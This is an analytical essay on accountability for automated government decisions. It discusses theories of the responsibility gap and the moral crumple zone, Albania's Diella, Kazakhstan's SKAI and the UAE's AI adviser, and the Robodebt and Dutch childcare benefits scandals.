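The grants office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data. The remaining staff design and manage the system, answer questions or deal with objections.

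Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could consider why the driver had been speeding. After a 1990 reform, cameras and computers came to issue most fines at fixed rates. Drivers could no longer get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign had been missing.

These changes stopped officials' prejudices from affecting individual grants, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which full support from rule-based software improved the legal quality of decisions. But discretion had moved to the people who wrote the software. They decided how to define vague terms, which data to use and which systems to connect, and each choice applied to every case.

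Ordinary appeals are poorly suited to finding such choices. An appeal usually tests whether the agency applied its rules correctly to one person. If the designers misread the statute, the program will apply their misreading consistently, and an internal reviewer who relies on the same manual will confirm the result. Even if the worker wins, the agency can correct her case and leave the code unchanged, so people who did not appeal keep getting the wrong result. Appeals do sometimes reach the design, as when a Dutch administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-grant software.

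Bovens and Zouridis argue that writing decision-making software is a form of legislation, so parliament should be able to check how designers have translated its rules into code. They also propose specialist supervision, perhaps by the national audit office, and publication of the decision trees. Hardship clauses would let officials depart from the rules in cases the designers had not foreseen.

These proposals suit fixed rules better than learned models. The designers of a learned model use discretion when they choose the past cases it is trained on, the outcome it predicts and the score at which the agency acts. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extend the idea of system-level bureaucracy to organisations that use data science in this way.

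### Many hands

Designers rarely work alone. A legislature writes the benefit rule, officials interpret it, a vendor's programmers turn it into code, and another agency supplies the income data. Each contribution may look reasonable, yet together they can wrongly cut off someone's income. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a term from political theorist Dennis Thompson. Outsiders cannot work out who contributed what, and officials have often changed jobs before the harm becomes obvious.

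Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond:

- It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, as courts often do. The worker gets her money without a search for culprits, but taxpayers provide it, and the officials may change nothing.
- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything, as parliaments do with ministers. This gives parliament a definite person to question, though perhaps one who knows nothing about the code.
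- It can hold any member responsible for what the whole organisation did. Bovens thinks this is appropriate only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet that decides collectively.
- It can judge each person by their own contribution. This is the fairest approach, but it requires evidence of who did what.

Software can make that evidence easier to find. Programmers commonly use version-control systems, which record who changed which line of code and when. Few paper-based offices kept such precise records. These records help only if the agency preserves them and its contract gives it access to those held by the vendor.

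Responsibility can also be split between governments. Engin and colleagues give the example of health care in Scotland and Wales, where devolved governments run the service but the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices, including AI systems. If such a system harms a patient, the ministers who run her hospital may not have set the rules the system had to meet.

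### The responsibility gap

With many hands, somebody is responsible and the difficulty is finding them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, a former programmer, argued that for some machines there may be nobody to find. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
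2. The makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for it.
4. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument does not apply to a program with simple fixed rules, because it does what somebody told it to do. The argument fits a learned benefits model better, but its second step is doubtful even there. The agency may not be able to predict that the model will refuse this particular worker, but it can test the model in advance and find that the model wrongly refuses about 4 in every 100 eligible claimants. If the agency then uses the model anyway, it cannot call the errors unforeseeable. The argument is stronger for systems that keep learning after release, because their behaviour may have changed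 since they were tested.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers on the responsibility gap into those who doubt it exists, those who accept it but are not very concerned, and those who consider it a serious problem. Daniel Tigard, who doubts it exists, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that people who want to halt AI because of the gap and people who want to bridge it both wrongly assume that the technology creates one. The philosopher Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to specify when they occur and why they would matter.

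The simplest reason for doubt is that somebody chose to use the system. Officials who deploy a model they cannot predict are answerable for that choice, just as a man who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground is answerable for doing so, even though he cannot predict whom it will bite.

Defenders of the gap can reply that this makes officials responsible for taking a risk, not for the refusal itself. If officials tested the model carefully, monitored it and had good reason to think it better than the alternatives, blaming them for a freak error seems unfair. This is plausible, but it seems just as unfair to blame a careful doctor whose patient reacts badly to a drug. The worker may also want more than blame. Even if nobody did anything wrong, the agency can still be accountable to her by explaining what happened and answering questions about it, and the state can compensate her.

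Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and a machine could relieve people of part of the burden of choosing. An official might be glad not to decide which of two homeless families gets the only free flat. But the family that loses still needs a reason, so at most the argument justifies sparing the official blame.

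Matthias has since described the problem as partly one of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. A government has more leverage over a vendor than most buyers do, because it can refuse to buy a system unless the vendor agrees to explain it and pay for its failures.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can also wrongly fall on someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

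One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although reliance on automation had left them with little practice flying by hand under such conditions.

A caseworker who signs off a model's refusals is in a similar position. Whether she deserves blame for missing an error depends on whether she had access to the evidence, time to read it and the power to reject the model's proposal without damaging her performance record. If the agency denied her these, its managers bear more of the blame than she does.

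However, the idea can excuse too much. A caseworker who had the medical file and an hour to read it but signed without looking has done something wrong. Elish's cases also illustrate a pattern without measuring how common it is.

### Should the system itself be liable?

If it is so hard to find the right person, the law could treat the system as a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The best case for such a status does not depend on machines being conscious:

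1. The law already treats companies as persons, so that they can own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. Someone harmed by an autonomous system may be unable to prove that any particular human was at fault.
3. If the system were a legal person with its own insurance or funds, the victim could claim from it without proving human fault.
4. Limited personhood could therefore compensate people who would otherwise get nothing.

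In an address to AI researchers on October 30, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality. He warned that doing so could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. He called instead for independent oversight, clear accountability mechanisms and remedies for harm.

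Supporters of personhood can answer that the law could let victims sue the operator as well as the system, just as a company's legal status does not make its directors immune. But a company acts through people whom a court can question, fine or ban from running another company. An electronic person might have no such people, and its owner could leave it with too little money to pay its victims.

The case for legal personhood for AI systems is weak for public decisions, even if it succeeds elsewhere, because the state can already pay compensation. A legislature that wants to compensate people without proof of fault can make the agency strictly liable. Allowing the worker to sue the model too would help the worker little and would let the agency shift blame to the model.

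### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Who could have known? The relevant evidence includes test results, complaints, lost appeals and warnings from staff, along with the date each person received them. Someone who chose not to test a system could have known about the errors that a test would have found.
2. Who could have stopped it? This requires both legal power and a practical way to use it. A caseworker may have noticed the errors without being able to pause the program, while a minister who could have paused it may never have heard of them.
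3. Who had to explain? A press release does not count, because the agency chooses what to put in it. What matters is whether a forum could demand answers, and whether it got them in time to prevent further harm.
4. Who paid? Costs include lost jobs and reputations as well as compensation, which usually comes from taxpayers. Claimants may have paid first, with months of missing income.

The person who takes the blame may not be the person at fault. If a caseworker lost her job over errors she could neither detect nor prevent, she was a moral crumple zone. If a minister knew about the errors and could have stopped them, he was to blame, so there was no responsibility gap. If no forum made him explain himself, the failure was one of accountability.

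## AI systems given official titles and seats: case reports

Ministers answer to parliament and company directors to shareholders, so if a government gives either post to an AI system, some person or institution has to answer in its place. Albania gave a chatbot the title of minister in September 2025, and later that month Kazakhstan's government put a neural network on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. The United Arab Emirates planned for an AI adviser to join its cabinet in January 2026. No public record shows the Albanian or the Kazakh system making a binding decision.

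### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a help feature on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services and documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft and released it in January 2025. It ran on language models from OpenAI, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guided its replies. Diella directed people to the right service, while the website's existing systems produced the documents. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress.

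Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a member of his new cabinet on September 11, 2025, and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible" (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). Albanian prosecutors had brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials, and courts had convicted 10 (Brojka, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, 2026).

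Two presidential decrees provided the legal basis for Diella, the virtual minister. Decree 331 of September 12 appointed Rama as prime minister, and Decree 333 of September 15 appointed the cabinet. Each contained a provision on Diella, and together they made Rama responsible for it. Neither gave Diella the power to award contracts.

*"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament on September 18, arguing that the decree had made it part of his own responsibilities. The avatar spoke for three minutes on two large screens. Its script included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that opposition members banged on their desks and that the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme,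 which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

Parliament is the body that can question Rama about Diella, but most of the debate in which it could have done so never took place. The opposition blamed the governing Socialists for cancelling the debate, although its own protest had put pressure on the speaker to cut it short.

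### Whether Diella has decided a tender

No public evidence shows that Diella has decided a tender. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that nothing public showed Diella had begun making decisions autonomously. Three months later Brojka wrote that AKSHI was expected to buy a different system for procurement, and described Rama's announcement as bordering on public relations. AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions.

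In a decision published in November 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court appeared to credit Diella with a larger role. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court regarded Diella as a platform for processing data in public tenders. But the court was deciding Diella's legal status and did not audit any contracts. "Processing data" could mean anything from sorting documents to ranking bids. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) summarised the same decision as finding that Diella exercises no public functions.

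On this evidence, Diella is currently a website assistant with a minister's title, and it may also be used to handle tender data. Its degree of delegation is therefore the lowest, title only, or at most advice.

Albanian law would allow AI to do more. Under 2024 amendments to the procurement law, AI may help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. It may also automatically freeze a tender when a firm complains, and release it depending on the response to the complaint. Brojka objects that the amendments do not specify which systems agencies may use, how to monitor those systems, or which institution is liable when they go wrong.

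A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could still help. It could give outsiders fewer opportunities to influence an evaluation, and numerical criteria could replace vague ones such as "sufficient". These gains are plausible, but they do not require calling the software a minister. Brazil's comptroller general, for example, developed a fraud-detection system called Alice that has no cabinet seat. Brojka's main worry about data is that a model trained on past awards, some of them corrupt, might keep favouring the same firms and make their success look impartial.

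### The arrests at AKSHI and the actor's lawsuit

In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest for the director general of AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella, and for her deputy. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including several businessmen and a police official. Anti-corruption prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners of AKSHI's tenders in advance and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints.

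By August 2026, prosecutors had investigated 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Police had arrested the last fugitive, but prosecutors had not yet proved the allegations in court.

The accusations concern officials and businessmen, so the case is not evidence that Diella failed. If true, however, they describe forms of corruption that software would not prevent. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reported that investigators suspected bidders may have dictated the tender criteria. If a firm writes the criteria, even a program that applies them correctly will give that firm the highest score. Software also cannot stop a businessman from threatening a rival. If a program released a tender as soon as the rival withdrew a complaint, the businessman would benefit from the threat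 sooner than if a clerk handled the tender.

Whether the promise of incorruptible tenders can be kept depends on who sets the criteria and who controls the system. AKSHI manages the infrastructure Diella runs on, so the accusations against AKSHI's leaders damage Diella's credibility even if Diella has never handled a tender.

A separate dispute concerns Diella's face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha says she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing their use on e-Albania for one year, and that nobody told her the avatar would become a minister. She found out while watching the presentation of the cabinet. She has sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million in moral damages. The government replied that her claim has no basis.

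Bisha could bring her claim even though Diella was not a legal person, because she could sue the prime minister, a company and public bodies. Her case supports the view that legal personhood for AI would add little where the state is already accountable.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. On October 8, 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. Its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), considers three grounds on which it might have had jurisdiction and finds that none applied:

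| What the court may review | Why it could not do so here |
|---|---|
| Whether general rules made by public bodies comply with the constitution | The provisions had a legal effect on the prime minister as an individual. They created no new powers or structures, so they were not general rules. |
| Disputes between branches of government over their powers | The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and none had directly harmed them. |
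| Whether a constitutional official is eligible for office | The case involved no actual constitutional official. |

The court also stated more broadly that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

The court's full decision, published on November 9, describes the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own. The court also found no "ministry" in the legal sense, because Diella has no organisation, assets or independent legal responsibility. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

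The decrees remained in force, so the government kept its virtual minister. But the ruling leaves the title with no legal powers attached.

The court's third finding was that the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to Diella, because Diella is not a person who could hold the office. A government can therefore give software a minister's title without the checks that a human candidate faces. This is tolerable as long as the software has no power, and the court held that Diella has none.

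Diella's role would be harder to accept if it began ranking bids and an official approved every ranking. The official would still formally hold the power, but a losing firm might argue that the tool had in effect replaced the official's judgement, which the court's principle forbids. The announcement does not specify how much reliance on a tool would amount to replacing a public power, but a record of how often the official departed from the rankings would be good evidence of whether that had happened.

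Rama has since described Diella in terms close to the court's. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations on September 25, 2026, that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy". He added that every decision with public impact must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account. He said Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable.

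This is a better case for Diella than the promise of incorruptible tenders, but it still leaves room for corruption. If a named official must answer for each contract, that official presumably keeps some discretion, and somebody can try to bribe them. Software might narrow that discretion and give investigators a clearer record.

### A neural network on a Kazakh board

On September 26, 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, by the government's decision. A seat on the board normally carries a vote. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

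Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent digital member "with voting rights". The system combines a Kazakh language model with the fund's documents, including board decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, to keep the data in the country. Nurlan Zhakupov, who heads the fund's management, called the appointment "a quantum leap" in which people and technology would begin making decisions together.

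Officials argue that SKAI can remember far more than any director and has no career to protect. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) says it can process financial and market data in real time, forecast risks and recommend a decision on each agenda item. According to the same account, SKAI should reduce the influence of "human factors" and make the fund's governance more transparent. The news agency Fergana asked whether SKAI was simply a publicity stunt.

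The official account of SKAI's first board meeting, in October 2025, does not settle the question. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge in the first nine months of 2024 to 721 billion in the same period of 2025. According to the account, the number of contracts rose from 414 to 7,227. The 2024 figure looks wrong, because it would mean that the fund had fewer contracts than suppliers (516). Readers cannot tell whether the error, if it is one, came from SKAI, its data or the press office.

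The account does not mention a vote by SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the fund's summary for 2025, reports 21 board meetings and 79 matters considered but gives no breakdown of votes. The evidence that SKAI has the right to vote is therefore the fund's own statement, and the published record does not show SKAI voting.

SKAI's status is also inconsistent. The fund announced SKAI as an independent member, but its summary does not list SKAI among the four independent directors. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, does include SKAI in the size of the board, which it gives as "eight people" although only seven members are human.

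If all seven human directors vote yes or no, they cannot tie. SKAI's vote, if it counts, can turn a four-to-three majority into a tie. Investors would then need to know whether the vote was valid.

Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, doubts that company law allows the appointment. The law on joint-stock companies restricts board membership to "a natural person", meaning a human being. A special law governs the fund, but the general law applies wherever the special law doesn't set a different rule.

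The fund defended the appointment in a reply to an association of minority shareholders, citing a provision of the special law under which the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov answers that this provision determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. This seems the better reading, because if the power to elect removed every restriction on eligibility, the government could also put a company on the board, even though Kazakhstan's general company law does not recognise companies as directors.

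Ordinary board procedure creates further difficulties. Directors may not delegate their work, but SKAI depends on people to upload its documents and set up its participation in meetings. When the board votes by post, someone would have to sign SKAI's ballot, and it is unclear whether that ballot would count towards the quorum. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to seek written assurances that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part in it.

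Such a challenge may never come. Under the provisions Ospanov cites, a director can contest a board decision only if they were absent or voted against it. The only other possible claimant is a shareholder, and the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. The absence of a lawsuit would therefore not show that the appointment is lawful.

SKAI's independence is doubtful for practical reasons too. An independent director is supposed to keep some distance from management, but the fund supplies SKAI's documents and one of the fund's companies runs the hardware. A human director can ask a former colleague or an outside expert whether a report is misleading. SKAI could spot a contradiction between two documents, but it might never detect that another relevant document had not been uploaded.

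When President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised corruption at Samruk-Kazyna in December 2026, SKAI had been on the board for more than 14 months. The corruption counts against SKAI only if it involved matters that came before the board after September 2025 and the data SKAI received showed signs of it. But the criticism is a reason not to treat an AI board member as proof of clean management. The fund's human directors, its managers and the government still answer for the fund.

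The name SKAI now covers more than the board member. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, Zhakupov describes SKAI as a company-wide family of AI tools that includes a central data platform. Those tools could be useful even if the board seat is not, so a reported success for "SKAI" may have nothing to do with the board's decisions.

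### An adviser to the UAE cabinet

The United Arab Emirates gave its system a more modest role. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said it would analyse decisions as they arose, give technical advice and make policy more effective.

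International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, had already set a precedent in business by creating a board observer called Aiden Insight, which follows discussions and offers analysis. Neither system has a vote, so neither raises the ballot and quorum problems that SKAI does.

An advisory seat is the easiest of these arrangements to defend, since ministers still make the decisions and can ignore poor advice. It is also the hardest to check, because cabinets meet in private. Unless the government publishes both the advice and the decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether ministers question the system's advice or adopt all of it. Ministers in the Emirates answer mainly to the country's rulers, because the Federal National Council, its closest equivalent to a parliament, is largely consultative.

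The government's 2026 plan to use AI agents across its departments may matter more than the cabinet seat, because agents could process applications as well as comment on policy. If an agent handled residence permits, the important facts would be which decisions it could make on its own, how often it was wrong, and whether appeals went to a person who could change the result.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

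In 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" to settle small claims under €7,000. The program would decide each case, and a human judge would hear appeals. This would have delegated much more authority to an AI system than a title or an advisory seat does. Newspapers and academic articles repeated the story for years.

In 2022 the ministry denied that it had such a project or any ambition to replace judges. It said it was looking for ways to automate routine steps in court procedure, such as those for issuing payment orders. This denial also came from a government, but it is more credible than a boast would have been, because the ministry was declining credit for a world first.

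Governments that announce an AI minister or director have little reason to publicise bad advice or advice that everyone ignored. Their announcements are therefore good evidence of the system's title and what they hoped it would do, but poor evidence of how it performed. Outside recognition may add little to that evidence. In February 2026, Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, from more than 1,500 entries, when there was still no public evidence that it had decided a tender.

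Other records could provide some of the missing evidence. Board minutes could show what SKAI recommended before the directors voted, and whether any of them changed their minds. Albania could publish the number of bidders, the prices they offered and the successful complaints for each contract, before and after it introduced an AI system. Even then, a fall in corruption would not prove that the system caused it, because prosecutors were arresting people over AKSHI's tenders during the same period.

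Announcements also direct attention to the systems that governments want people to notice, and away from ones like Robodebt's.

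## Official inquiries into automated welfare decisions

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. For years, ministers insisted that it changed nothing about how the government assessed benefits. Most of the public record of what it did comes from a royal commission. Parliamentary committees, auditors and courts have documented two other schemes that also wrongly demanded money from people on benefits: the one behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, a program that Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud.

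### How income averaging invented debts

Australian law ties each fortnight's benefit to what the person earned in that fortnight. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the figures employers had given the tax office. Those figures often covered a whole year. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the department divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

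A simplified example shows what this could do. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, which she reports correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose people can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 60 cents for each further dollar:

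- (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.60 = A$510 overpaid per fortnight
- A$510 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$6,630

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of A$6,630. A 10% penalty, which Robodebt routinely added, would raise it to A$7,293. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this does not help her because she was not claiming then.

The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and people on benefits often have irregular work. An expert who reported to the royal commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

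Deanna Amato was one of those former students. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, told her she owed A$2,754 for a period in 2012. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), it had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, and she learned of the debt only when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank what she had earned, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

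### The burden of proof

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those in which an overpayment looked most likely. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government treated a mismatch as a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

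Disproving an alleged debt was often impractical. The letters asked about income from up to five years earlier, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Those who logged on and confirmed the annual income figure, which was often correct, were not warned that the department would average it.

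Many people never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would raise most debts without hearing from the people concerned. By January 27, 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

On the scale of delegation, this was close to an automatic decision with review on request, though the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

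In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

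In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. Newspapers soon reported many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and a young man's suicide. The royal commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

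Several institutions that might have stopped the scheme failed to do so:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Officials first supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging, and when the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice they handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the system raised accurate debts, which ministers cited as proof that it was lawful.
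- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not use them.
- A law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. The department that had commissioned the advice left it in draft and did not act on it.

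The tribunal's experience supports Bovens and Zouridis's worry that appeals correct individual cases but leave the system unchanged. Changing the system took a test case. In September 2019, with two challenges before the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and conceded days later that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had been unlawful.

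Front-line staff also raised concerns, but they had no power to halt the scheme. Ministers and the heads of the two departments did.

### Who had to explain, and who paid

The royal commission heard from 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

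In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the Department of Human Services. It found, among other things, that Campbell had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. Neither woman faced a sanction, because both had left the service. The four officials still in the service faced penalties such as fines and demotion, though one retired first.

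The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four did not act corruptly as the law defines it. They included Morrison, according to AAP's *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*. This is consistent with the royal commission's criticism of him, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

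Withnell and Wilson are unlikely to face trial. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them to prosecutors because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal case. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such bodies can compel people to answer, but in exchange prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. The public learned more about what happened, but punishment became less likely.

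From 2020 the government refunded the money it had taken from victims and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. Documents uncovered by the royal commission later allowed the victims' lawyers to argue that officials had knowingly broken the law or had not cared whether they did. In 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement of A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

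Beach approved the new robodebt class action settlement on June 23, 2026. People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, or apply for more if they can document their losses. People who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a robodebt materially contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed payments as expected to start in mid-2028, by which time some people will have waited more than a decade.

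Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether officials committed misfeasance in public office, the legal wrong of knowingly or recklessly abusing public power. Beach said, however, that the case for misfeasance grew stronger from 2017, and that making the government liable for its officials' acts would have been "smooth sailing".

The government expected a package of measures including Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so much of it may be money the government was never owed, and taxpayers covered the rest.

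### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks after the end of the year whether they were entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose a couple received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,500, but had receipts for only €1,200. A proportionate rule would have cut only part of their allowance. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €10,000, and a few years of such debts could bankrupt a family. Officials also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled, often on weak evidence, as acting with intent or gross negligence.

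This rule came from officials' reading of the law, not from a computer. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019, when it held that the law allowed a proportionate approach.

The administration's risk model did a different job. From 2013 a self-learning program gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. They could not see why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the administration stopped using in 2018. (The model was separate from SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system, which a court stopped in 2020.)

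In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax administration's use of nationality in its model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had searched by nationality when they looked for organised fraud, so discrimination came from their own searches as well as from the model. The authority further found that the administration had unlawfully kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million people. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million, which was paid by one part of the state to another.

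Senior officials had warnings well before that. In 2014, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of hundreds of families who used it. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser who later became the junior minister in charge of compensation, wrote that the administration had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Managers set her advice aside, and it did not become public until 2020. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of 232 of the families.

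In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee blamed all three branches of the state in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). Ministers could have told officials to stop reclaiming whole allowances, parliament could have changed the law, and judges could have interpreted it differently much sooner. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The government resigned on January 15, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed in office. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that the state had been blind to people and the law, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

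Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages before the state paid them anything. Parents it recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and relief from many of their debts, and can claim more if their losses were greater. By 2025 about 69,000 people had applied and the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses, which take a long time to assess for each family.

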